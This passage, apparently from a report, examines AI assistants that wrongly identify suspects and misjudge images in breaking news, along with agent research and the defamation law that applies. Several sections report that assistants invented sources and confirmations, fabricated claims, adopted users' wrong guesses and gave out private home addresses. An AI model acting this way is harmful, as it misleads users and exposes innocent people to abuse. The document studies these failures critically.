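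Enhancement can also degrade real evidence, and the faces it invents can lead people to doubt a correct identification as well as accept a false one. *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025) found that applying restoration tools to every image "systematically" harmed recognition, and that a picture can look better to people while becoming worse evidence. After the arrest in the Kirk case, some social media users doubted that police had the right man because his mugshot didn't match a widely shared surveillance photograph. According to Cooper and Farid, that photograph had been enhanced with AI software, which invented nearly all of the facial features.

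### Full Fact's trial

People more often ask an assistant whether a picture is real, or what a video shows. In February 2026, Full Fact began testing three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT on claims it was about to check. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask, and put it to the models before and after publishing the article.

In five months they found 39 major errors, 32 of them involving images or video. The list counts a claim once even if several models got it wrong. For example, one entry covers Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

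Grok and some of the other models accepted AI-generated pictures of real news events as authentic, including pictures of an arson attack on Jewish charity ambulances. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and classified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It also misidentified a video of a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton after Henry Nowak's death.

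The most worrying answers were about a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv, which put the fire in the wrong country and blamed a government for it. ChatGPT said the clip matched footage of a burning building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv that the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on October 26, 2024. Nobody had compared the two videos, but the outlet, date and street made it sound as if somebody had. A user would have to look for the N12 footage to discover the mistake.

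Publication helped in several cases. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected themselves, and some cited Full Fact when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models continued to call a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission real. Grok corrected a false statement about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly claimed he wasn't the mayor of New York.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact had used the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to them. OpenAI said this wasn't the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. X didn't respond.

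OpenAI's point about links is serious. If a model couldn't open the post, the trial didn't test how well it examines images. But its answer should then have made clear that it couldn't access the picture. Google's objection is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the company's newest generation at the time, and Google did its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when published corrections may have been available. The retest therefore can't show what answer someone would have got from the website on the first day.

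The trial doesn't give an error rate, because Full Fact didn't report how many answers it assessed. Thirty-nine errors would be about 20% of 200 answers but about 2% of 2,000. The list also isn't a fair ranking of the models, because Full Fact tested three versions of Gemini and only one version of each of the others.

### How small errors build up

An agent's investigation depends on many such judgments. Suppose it has to find the earliest copy of a video, work out where someone filmed it, work out when, read the company name on a van, and find that company in a business register. If each step is right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is

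0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

About 23 in 100 investigations would contain at least one mistake. With 20 steps, which is not many for an agent that opens dozens of pages, the figure would rise to 64 in 100.

The steps in a real investigation usually depend on one another. If the agent gets the place wrong, it may search the wrong register and find a company there that seems to fit. If each step is right 95% of the time when the earlier steps were right, the chance that all five are right is still 77%. But the mistakes are now consistent with one another, so a person reading the report is less likely to notice them.

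A final check can help a lot. If it caught 80% of the flawed investigations, fewer than 5 in 100 investigations would get through with a mistake. But the check has to use new evidence. Comparing Grok's invented face with a photograph of the Missouri gun shop owner would only have found the same resemblance again.

Some agents divide the work among several models, one of which, the orchestrator, hands out tasks. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced the errors in the final reports of three such systems. The orchestrator introduced 52.6% of the errors in one system, 84.7% in another and all of them in the third. The remaining errors in the first two began with other models and carried through to the report. One system sometimes cited its own notes instead of the source documents.

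*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked individual claims by six research agents against the pages they had retrieved. On 100 tasks chosen because they were likely to cause errors, the agents fabricated roughly 10% to 15% of their claims. In the five agents whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps relied on an earlier fabrication, so mistakes evidently don't always lead to more mistakes. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that did lead to others came in the first third of the investigation.

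The part of this test most relevant to the early hours of a crisis is a set of 25 questions with no answer. Zhan's team made them by changing details, such as a date, in answerable questions until no answer fitted. Each agent had two attempts at each question, and one correct attempt was enough. Gemini recognized none of the impossible questions, Grok 8%, OpenAI's agent 28% and Perplexity 32%. Agents from Qwen and Salesforce recognized 72% and 80%, but answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly. None of the six could reliably tell when to stop looking, which an agent searching for a killer's name two hours after an attack would need to do.

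### How an early guess steers the search

Zhan and colleagues also found that the agents relied more on what they retrieved early in a search, even when later pages were more relevant. The agents preferred repeated information too, ignoring 84% of the small groups of highly relevant passages and 74% of the large ones. If an agent finds thousands of posts about Tobin Arkwell, the invented suspect in Wexcombe, before it finds the single police statement, both habits would lead it to rely more on the posts.

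Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a user suggests an answer. They built small invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so they knew every right answer, and had ten models search the documents. In one experiment they asked who had written a book of tables, then added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

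Adding a wrong guess of this kind lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The difference is encouraging because it shows that an agent can check a user's suspicion without adopting it.

The models that followed the user's guess failed at different stages. Luna found much less of the evidence against Corvane and the other wrong candidates, partly because it tended to include the name the user had suggested in its searches, and the simple search tool returned documents containing that name. MiniMax M2.5 usually found and opened the opposing evidence, but in 45% of those cases it still gave a wrong answer that mentioned the user's candidate.

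No single instruction fixed both problems. When Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading answer, GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23. MiniMax opened more opposing evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. A developer therefore needs to test an instruction such as "consider other suspects" on the particular model before relying on it to make an agent safer.

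A misleading first search result can have a similar effect. When Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer, nine of the ten models became measurably more likely to choose the wrong answer. When they instead gave the models all the evidence at once, the order had a detectable effect on only one model. The two setups also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Still, having a fresh copy of the model read all the collected evidence together before the agent names anyone might help.

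Agents can also get stuck on an unproductive line of inquiry. Qwen3-Next chose a productive search in every case when it started fresh, in 87% of cases after reading ten irrelevant steps, and in only 23.5% after ten steps along a dead end. Most of the other models were much less prone to this. The documents in the test had a median length of only 17 or 18 words, so the figures won't apply exactly to the live web.

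Other researchers have tried to make agents less likely to stick with their first hypothesis. *DeepRewind* (2026) gave an agent running on the older model GPT-4o the least plausible of five beliefs as its starting point, and later evidence overturned 46.4% of the conclusions the agent accepted. Adding software that held back risky conclusions, and undid the reasoning built on any that failed, reduced premature conclusions by 59.1% across the main tests. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) proposes that an agent start with several hypotheses and investigate them in separate branches. It warns that more searching may otherwise only make the agent "more confident in a narrow and misleading path".

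Five branches that each investigate a different suspect could still produce five accusations. Branches would help only if at least one of them considered that nobody may be able to identify the person yet.

### What professional investigators do

Human investigators also favor their first ideas, and their professional standards are meant to correct for this. One of the best known is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a guide to using public online information to investigate war crimes and human rights violations. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) wrote it with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and published the final edition in 2022.

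The Protocol tells investigators to develop several working hypotheses without favoring any. Before searching, they should write down what they know, what they assume and what they don't know. They should try different search terms and search engines, and it may help to decide in advance what information would clear a suspect and what would incriminate one. If the people looking for the Minneapolis officer had written "we are assuming this is his face", the weakness of their identification would have been obvious.

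Other rules deal with preserving evidence, because people delete posts and platforms remove them. For use in court, an investigator should save at least the page's web address, its underlying code and a dated capture of the whole page. The Protocol also recommends a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of a picture changes its hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator saved it, but not that the picture was genuine in the first place. The original frame is more useful for that, since anyone who compares it with Grok's version can see that the camera recorded only a mask.

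Agents should be very good at this part of the work, because they can log every search and save every page without getting tired. A reviewer could go back to the step where a name first appeared. But the Protocol also says someone must be able to explain automated processes in court. A developer can produce a log of a language model's searches, but explaining why the model named one man rather than another is much harder.

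Some of the rules protect people who appear in an investigation. Investigators should collect only what they need, and should generally choose items by hand rather than gather everything automatically. They should protect the safety of the accused as well as witnesses and survivors, and correct their own errors or report them to someone who can limit the harm. The Protocol warns that harmless pieces of public information can identify someone once an investigator combines them. An agent combines such pieces quickly, so the limit on collection matters even more for an agent than for a person.

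The Protocol sets standards but doesn't measure how many mistakes they prevent. International investigations can also take years, while an assistant's users want an answer in minutes. Agents can automate the record-keeping that quickly, but they shouldn't name anyone if there hasn't been time to test the rival explanations.

### What agents can usefully do

Dating and locating footage is probably the best use of an agent in the early hours of a crisis. If it finds a copy of a video posted in 2022, the video can't show an attack in 2026. Finding an earlier copy would have settled one of the claims in Full Fact's trial, in which Grok said an old video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv. Failing to find an earlier copy proves much less, because the video may not have been posted before or the search may have missed it.

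To locate a video, an agent can compare buildings, signs and roads with maps and satellite images. It should show the comparison so that the user can check it. For example, it could say, "The entrance in this frame matches this photograph of Glasgow Central Station." ChatGPT's confident answer about Corkidi Street included no such comparison. A mistake about a place is less likely to harm a private person than a mistake about a face, though it can still lead people to blame the wrong country or bring strangers to someone's home.

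Finding the original source of a picture can protect someone, as the old award article could have protected Christi Hill. An agent can also describe people without identifying them. A description such as "A man in a green jacket leaves by the east door at 2:04" may help police and reporters put events in order. If a user asks the agent to reveal a hidden face, it should refuse and explain that the picture doesn't contain the missing features. Labeling a generated face "AI-generated" isn't enough, since people can crop out the label, and even a real likeness is weak evidence of guilt.

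Agents should follow a stricter rule for home addresses. *Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026) cites a test by Futurism in which Grok gave current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 private people. The privacy researcher Justin Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI a general question about finding somebody's address. All four refused at first, but two gave general directions after a second question. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Sherman didn't give the assistants a person's name.

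In a crisis, an agent that names the wrong person and gives their correct address could send an angry stranger to that person's door. Checking the name more carefully doesn't remove the danger, because the stranger could also harm the relatives or neighbors of a correctly named suspect. Police have their own ways to find an address, so an assistant has no good reason to give one to a member of the public who asks about an attack.

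An agent that reaches a possible name through legitimate records should send the name and the evidence for each step privately to an editor or the police, much as the Sedition Hunters sent names to the FBI. An editor who received Steven Grove's name this way could have phoned his shop and learned that he had been in Missouri all day.

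## Who answers in law for an AI system's false accusation

If an assistant accuses an innocent person of an attack, that person may be able to sue the company that runs it. Courts have ruled on only a few such claims, nearly all about accusations that the software seems to have invented. In a crisis, an assistant more often repeats a false accusation that people are already posting, and judges have said much less about that.

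### What the accused person has to prove

Defamation law varies between US states, but Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives four elements that a plaintiff has to prove:

1. The defendant communicated the statement to someone other than the plaintiff. Lawyers call this publication.
2. It was a false statement of fact about the plaintiff.
3. The defendant was at fault. A private person usually has to show carelessness, while a public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.
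4. The statement harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

AI companies seldom dispute that the statement was false. Harm can be harder to prove, but Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has unusually good evidence of it. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed customers canceling contracts. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said Google searches had led them to believe the state's attorney general had sued the company. No government body had ever sued it. Wolf River says none of the pages cited in Google's AI Overview mentioned such a lawsuit.

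One customer gave up a contract worth $150,000, and the company has estimated its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. It sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to a federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. The case was still in pretrial in February, according to Quinn Emanuel, so the court had not yet ruled on whether Google is liable.

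### Proving that somebody saw the answer

The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that an answer to a single user can count as publication, provided the law treats the company, not the user who typed the prompt, as the speaker. In a Georgia case, OpenAI argued that a ChatGPT answer wasn't publication at all. Haynes Boone, another law firm, reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case but didn't explain why, so her decision gives other courts little guidance.

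A plaintiff also needs evidence that another person received the answer. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August 14 and October 17 that year. The statements included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of this was true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck's allegations against the company, even if true, wouldn't amount to a valid legal claim.

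In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams refused on July 24 to dismiss the suit. Starbuck had described two people who approached him about things that a Google AI product had told them. He also said that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constantly misrepresenting him. That is a good objection, since a language model doesn't ordinarily have a record of what it has told other users, and the number may well be another invention. But at this stage, a claim in a Delaware court only has to be possible, not probable.

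Adams also accepted that Starbuck had alleged enough about fault, partly because he says he sent Google's legal department two warnings before the statements appeared. For harm, she relied on his fear that someone would attack him or his family. Tennessee, where he lives, doesn't require a defamation plaintiff to show financial loss; evidence of humiliation or emotional distress can be enough. Mallinson and Hill described harm of this kind.

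The ruling lets Starbuck demand evidence from Google, but it doesn't make Google liable. He still has to prove that someone other than himself received the statements, which Adams thought might be difficult. She put off considering Google's disclaimers until there was more evidence. She didn't decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for this motion that it can. She took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable, "given the murky waters of defamation law in this context".

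Someone accused in a private chat would find publication even harder to prove, because they may never hear about the answer. Grok's public replies are easier to document, as long as somebody saves them before they disappear. Search summaries fall in between, since journalists saw the one that accused Hunter Kozak, but only Google could say how many other people did. A plaintiff who gets past a motion to dismiss can ask for the company's records, so rulings like Adams's are useful even when they settle no point of law.

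### Whether a reader would take it as fact

A false statement isn't defamatory if a reasonable reader wouldn't understand it as fact. OpenAI won a case partly on this ground in May 2025.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. He sued OpenAI in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, so it won without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

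First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the answer as "actual facts". ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the suit was filed. OpenAI's terms of use warned about inaccurate answers, and Riehl had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before. He also had the real complaint to compare with the answer. Cason found separately that Riehl hadn't believed the accusation, and within about 90 minutes he had established that it was false. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the outcome to the warnings and Riehl's disbelief.

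Cason also found that Walters hadn't shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and she refused to treat releasing a fallible product as negligence in itself. Her last ground concerned damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he also hadn't requested a retraction, which he had to do to claim punitive damages.

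The blog points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will fail. Cason's decision doesn't go that far, because she relied on several facts together. Two of the warnings applied specifically to that answer, and Riehl knew the subject and how ChatGPT tends to behave. Cason didn't have to decide whether "AI can make mistakes" would have been enough for an inexperienced user. Hardly anyone asking about the identity of an attacker two hours after an attack will have a document like Riehl's to check the answer against.

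AEI, an American think tank, argues that the decision encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems. It may, but a company could also respond by putting the same disclaimer on every answer, which is much less useful than a specific warning such as "I couldn't open this page". The media law blog Inforrm questions whether courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as AI systems become more accurate and people trust them more.

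Google makes a similar argument about its search summaries. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", and later that it was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Google replied that its summaries were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and cited a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes".

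In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of Keene's case proceed. He found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. In the Starbuck case, Adams couldn't tell which users had seen which warning. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike Georgia law as Google described it, doesn't require proof that the recipient believed the accusation. A developer therefore can't assume that a disclaimer will end a case early.

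Google's position is also commercially awkward. After the Kirk shooting, its spokesperson defended AI Overviews by saying that the vast majority of searches on the topic had returned accurate answers. People reassured by that statement have a reason to take the next answer as fact.

### The Munich ruling on whose words they are

A German court has gone further than any of the American ones. For certain searches, Google's AI Overviews had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the software had apparently confused the publishers with other companies that were dubious. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction (case 26 O 869/26) barring Google from repeating most of the claims. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes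 the judges' reasoning at length.

German courts have usually treated a search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that the search engine becomes liable once somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich judges instead held Google directly responsible for its summaries. They found that the summaries evaluated and combined other people's pages in Google's own words, and made claims that appeared on none of those pages. Only Google controlled the software and could check its statements against the source pages.

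The judges also reasoned that the law had spared search engines because people could hardly use the internet if search companies had to check every page they listed, but people can manage without AI summaries. And if Google weren't directly liable, the publishers would have had no effective remedy, because they couldn't sue the linked websites for an accusation those websites had never made.

Google argued that users could check the answers by following the links, and that people generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. They compared the summary to a newspaper teaser, which can make a publisher liable even if the reader never opens the article. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone considered it unreliable. The links might not have helped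 users anyway, since an analysis by the startup Oumi, cited by The Decoder, found that the linked pages failed to support 56% of the correct answers in AI Overviews.

Google had stopped displaying the disputed texts before the ruling. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because nothing prevented the software from generating the same claims again. By that reasoning, a German court would still have seen a risk of repetition after the summary about Kozak disappeared overnight. If no web page had accused him, his case looks very much like the publishers'.

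In the United States, the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, in one summary. Most of the facts in the summary were true of one man or the other. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, so the case may never produce a public ruling.

A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". Google also said the case concerned narrow, specific errors, not the way the feature works (TechHelp, *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*). On June 12 the company said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). The ruling was not yet final at that point (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The interim order requires Google to stop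 repeating certain claims but doesn't award the publishers damages.

Vetrugno sees three other German rulings heading the same way, though under different laws. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a company could be liable for an AI overview under competition law. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court (case 324 O 461/25) applied personality rights, which protect reputation among other things, to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The Hamburg ruling is probably the closest of the three to a false accusation against a person, but it also concerned something a chatbot had made up.

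### Section 230 and summaries of other people's posts

In the United States, a company might avoid all these questions by relying on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The statute bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so someone whom X users falsely accuse generally can't sue X for hosting their posts. But a company has no protection for information it provides itself, and the statute counts anyone who is even partly responsible for creating information as a provider of it.

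Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) compares AI summaries with social networks, which once displayed posts in reverse chronological order, much like a carrier relaying messages. The networks later began choosing which posts each person saw, and people still argue about whether Section 230 should cover those choices. The essay treats AI Overviews as a much clearer case.

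The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued since 2023 that Section 230 doesn't protect what an AI system writes. In *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, he concludes that Google could be liable in the United States for its AI's statements, though not for its search results. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh recorded after the Starbuck ruling, takes the same view. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled, and Adams's opinion in the Starbuck case doesn't mention Section 230.

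The argument for protection is much stronger when a system summarizes posts than when it invents an accusation. In a summary, the accusation comes from another person, and the system helps users find and understand what that person wrote, as a search engine does. Removing protection for summaries could also give companies a reason to display a rumor word for word, if that remained protected, rather than write "one user claims this without evidence".

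However, an AI summary always does more than repeat other people's words, because the software selects which posts to include, merges them and sets how certain the result sounds. It may leave out the doubt in the original posts, as people on Twitter did with the rumor about Sunil Tripathi, or add a false confirmation, as Grok did with the story about Mallinson.

Much therefore depends on what the system adds. The table uses the earlier example of Tobin Arkwell, the invented former trader whom thousands of posts falsely accuse of the Wexcombe attack. Its last column is an inference from the wording of the statute, because American courts haven't settled the question.

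| What the assistant displays | What the company's software has added | Argument for Section 230 protection |
|---|---|---|
| A user's post accusing Arkwell, word for word | Nothing, apart from choosing the post | Strong |
| "A user on X says Arkwell did it but gives no evidence" | A paraphrase and a warning | Reasonable |
| "Reports identify Arkwell as the attacker" | More certainty than the post deserved | Weak |
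| "CNN has confirmed that Arkwell was the attacker", when it hasn't | A confirmation that no source contains | Very weak |

Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so a person who reposts someone else's post unchanged may have a defense that an AI company loses by rewriting it. But Quinn Emanuel warns that people who copy an assistant's false answer into their own posts may also face defamation claims, and that their prompts and the answers they received could become evidence of what they knew.

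### When the rumor already existed

If Section 230 doesn't apply, the company usually can't avoid liability by naming its source. American law generally treats someone who repeats a defamatory claim as if they had made it themselves. A newspaper that prints "neighbors say he is the killer" can't defend itself merely by showing that the neighbors said so. Most states do protect a fair and accurate account of an official statement or court proceeding, though they differ on what counts as official. That protection might cover an assistant that repeated the New York police's accusation against Camden Lee, but not one that repeated a rumor from X.

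The rulings in the Walters, Starbuck, Keene and Munich cases don't decide who is liable when an assistant accurately summarizes a false rumor. ChatGPT invented the accusation against Walters, and the Munich judges found nothing in the linked pages to support what Google's AI had claimed. Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River all say that the sources the AI cited were fabricated or didn't contain the accusation.

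Only some of the Munich judges' reasoning would apply to a rumor. Suppose that, on the morning after the Bondi Junction stabbings, Google had shown German users a summary stating that Australia's Channel Seven was naming Benjamin Cohen as the attacker. Google would still have written the summary in its own words, but it would have accurately described a false report, so comparing it with the source would have revealed no mistake. Cohen could also pursue Channel Seven, which did settle with him. A court might then treat Google like an ordinary search engine, which is liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

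The result might be different if the summary had relied on the account with 37 followers that first posted Cohen's name. Cohen would have had little chance of compensation from the account's owner, so the judges' concern about leaving victims without a remedy would apply again.

If a company becomes liable only after someone complains, the person accused has little protection in the first hours. Christi Hill faced mass abuse within hours, and a company could easily take longer than that to read a complaint from her. A complaint may also fail to stop the false claims. Keene says that he first complained to Google in May 2025 and received a private apology, but that AI Overviews were still making false claims about him in late September 2026.

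In practice, AI answers often repeat a rumor and add a new claim. Grok took Mallinson's name from other people's posts but seems to have added the claim that three news organizations had verified the story. A lawyer for Mallinson could argue that this false confirmation was xAI's own statement, whatever a court decided about the name. Software that checked each sentence against its source would remove the confirmation but leave the name, because the posts contained it.

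Hill would probably have to sue in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. Inforrm expects this to be difficult when only one skeptical user saw the answer, as in the Walters case. Hill could point to death threats and being forced to move, but thousands of people were posting her name, and she would have to show that Grok's post itself caused serious harm. Inforrm adds that English courts have not yet decided who, if anyone, is the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

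## What care the law expects when news is urgent

Even if a court holds an AI company responsible for its assistant's words, the accused person usually has to show the company was at fault. Judges developed the rules on fault in cases about newspapers and broadcasters, which often have to publish before they can be certain. The rules make some allowance for haste, but they protect a publisher with a good source much more than one that repeats a rumor.

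### Negligence and actual malice

A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove negligence, which means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Public officials and public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Despite its name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. The evidence for it must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

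The U.S. Supreme Court established this division in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a lawyer for the family of a youth killed by a Chicago policeman. A magazine falsely called him a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record, and its editor made no effort to check. The Court treated Gertz as a private person, reasoning that private people have fewer ways to answer a false charge and haven't chosen the risks of public life. States can set their own standard of liability for defaming private people, as long as they require some fault. But a private person who proves just negligence can recover only for actual injury, which includes humiliation and mental suffering. Punitive damages require proof of actual malice.

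Michael Mallinson would almost certainly count as a private person, since he had done nothing to enter the controversy over Charlie Kirk's death. The justices thought that truly involuntary public figures must be "exceedingly rare". A federal appeals court held in 2014 that these rules protect a blogger as much as the institutional press, so an AI company could probably rely on them too.

Judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when

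cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that checking an answer about a recent crime for unsupported accusations costs one cent. The check prevents five false accusations per million answers, each of which would have done $20,000 of harm. The expected harm it prevents per answer is 0.000005 × $20,000, or 10 cents, so skipping it would look careless.

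Courts seldom make this calculation in defamation cases. Juries more often hear evidence of what careful people in the same trade do, but nobody has settled which trade an AI assistant belongs to. A reporter would call the police before naming a killer, while a search engine lists pages without checking them. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done. A plaintiff today could argue that at least one precaution is practical, because Google turns off AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news.

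In Gertz, the justices limited their ruling to statements whose content makes the danger to someone's reputation apparent. "Christi Hill was one of the officers" looks harmless by itself, and a developer might argue under American law that the sentence contained no warning. But anyone following the protests over Henry Nowak's death would have seen the danger, and a system that had just retrieved many angry posts about the officers would have had the warning in its search results.

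### A football story and a riot

In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court decided two cases together, *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* and *Associated Press v. Walker*. In the first, the Saturday Evening Post had accused Wally Butts, athletic director of the University of Georgia, of giving his team's secrets to Alabama's coach before the two teams played. The story came from an insurance salesman who said a telephone fault had let him overhear the two men. The magazine knew the salesman was on probation over bad checks. Before publication, none of its staff looked at his notes of the call, interviewed the man supposedly with him, or watched film of the game to test his story. The writer wasn't a football expert, and nobody asked one to check the article.

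In the second case, the Associated Press (AP) had reported that Edwin Walker, a former general, took command of a violent crowd at the University of Mississippi and led a charge against federal marshals. Walker said he had urged peaceful protest. AP's correspondent was on campus during the riot and reported to its Atlanta office almost immediately.

Butts kept $460,000 in damages, but Walker lost the $500,000 that the Texas courts had awarded him. Justice John Harlan explained the difference partly by the time available. He wrote that the football story was in no sense "hot news", whereas the public needed to hear about the riot at once. But he also considered the quality of AP's source. The correspondent seemed competent and had been at the riot, his dispatches were consistent except on a minor point, and they fitted what Walker had been saying in public that week. Urgency excused AP from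 further checks because its source was good, so Harlan's reasoning does not help a publisher that rushes out a story from a bad one.

Harlan wrote for only four of the nine justices. The other five preferred the actual malice test for public figures, which became the rule, so a public figure can't win today just by showing that a reporter fell far below normal standards. Chief Justice Earl Warren, whose vote decided the Butts case, found that the magazine had also been reckless. The time available probably matters more for private people, because a reporter with a month to check a story can reasonably be expected to check more than one with an hour.

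An assistant answering in the first hour of an attack has no correspondent at the scene, as AP did. If it repeats a news agency's eyewitness report, its position is still fairly close to AP's. Courts in several states protect a newspaper that reprints a reputable agency's story without reason to doubt it. An AI company might ask for the same protection, though no court appears to have ruled on this. If the assistant instead repeats thousands of posts about a resemblance, its source is no better than the insurance salesman.

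The reason for hurrying also differs. AP was reporting a riot on the night it happened, whereas an assistant answers in seconds because users expect it to. It could usually search for another minute without the delay harming anyone. A court could therefore ask whether the public needed the fact immediately or the user merely wanted it quickly. People near a station need to know right away that police are looking for an armed man there, but the public rarely needs the name of a man already in custody that urgently.

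### What counts as serious doubt

The U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) defined recklessness more precisely. St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, read on television a union member's sworn claim that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff. The claim was false, and St. Amant hadn't checked it with the people at the union office who might have known. The Court still ruled for him, holding that a publisher is reckless only if it "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, and that failing to investigate doesn't by itself prove recklessness. St. Amant had known the union member for about eight months, and he testified that he had verified other parts of the man's information.

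The justices acknowledged the objection that this test rewards ignorance, but answered that a publisher can't always win by claiming good faith. That defense is unlikely to persuade a court if the publisher invented the story, relied entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call, or made a claim so improbable that only a reckless person would have circulated it. A court may also find recklessness where there were obvious reasons to distrust the source. Justice Abe Fortas dissented because he thought St. Amant had a duty to check such a serious accusation before making it.

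Some AI accusations closely resemble these exceptions. The account with 37 followers that first named Benjamin Cohen was no better a source than an anonymous phone call. Grok apparently made up its claim that three news organizations had verified the story about Mallinson.

But the test depends on what somebody actually thought, and the comparison with a reporter fails here because probably nobody at xAI read the reply about Mallinson before it appeared. Even if the model assigned his name a low probability, that figure is a poor measure of doubt about his guilt. Some systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a log contained the words "this name comes only from anonymous posts" and the system's answer then identified the man as the killer, his lawyer would certainly want a jury to see it. No court appears to have decided whether such a log proves that the company itself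 had doubts.

In *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case that created the actual malice rule, the newspaper had printed an advertisement that articles in its own files contradicted. The justices didn't treat this as knowledge that the advertisement was false, because the staff responsible for it hadn't checked the files. An AI company could similarly say that its employees never saw the police denial in their system's search results. That argument seems weaker than the newspaper's, because the denial was in the model's input when it wrote the accusation.

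A company might avoid recording its system's doubts to protect itself from lawsuits. That could help against a politician, who has to prove actual malice. It should help much less against someone like Mallinson, because a jury deciding whether the company was negligent can ask what the company would have found if it had looked.

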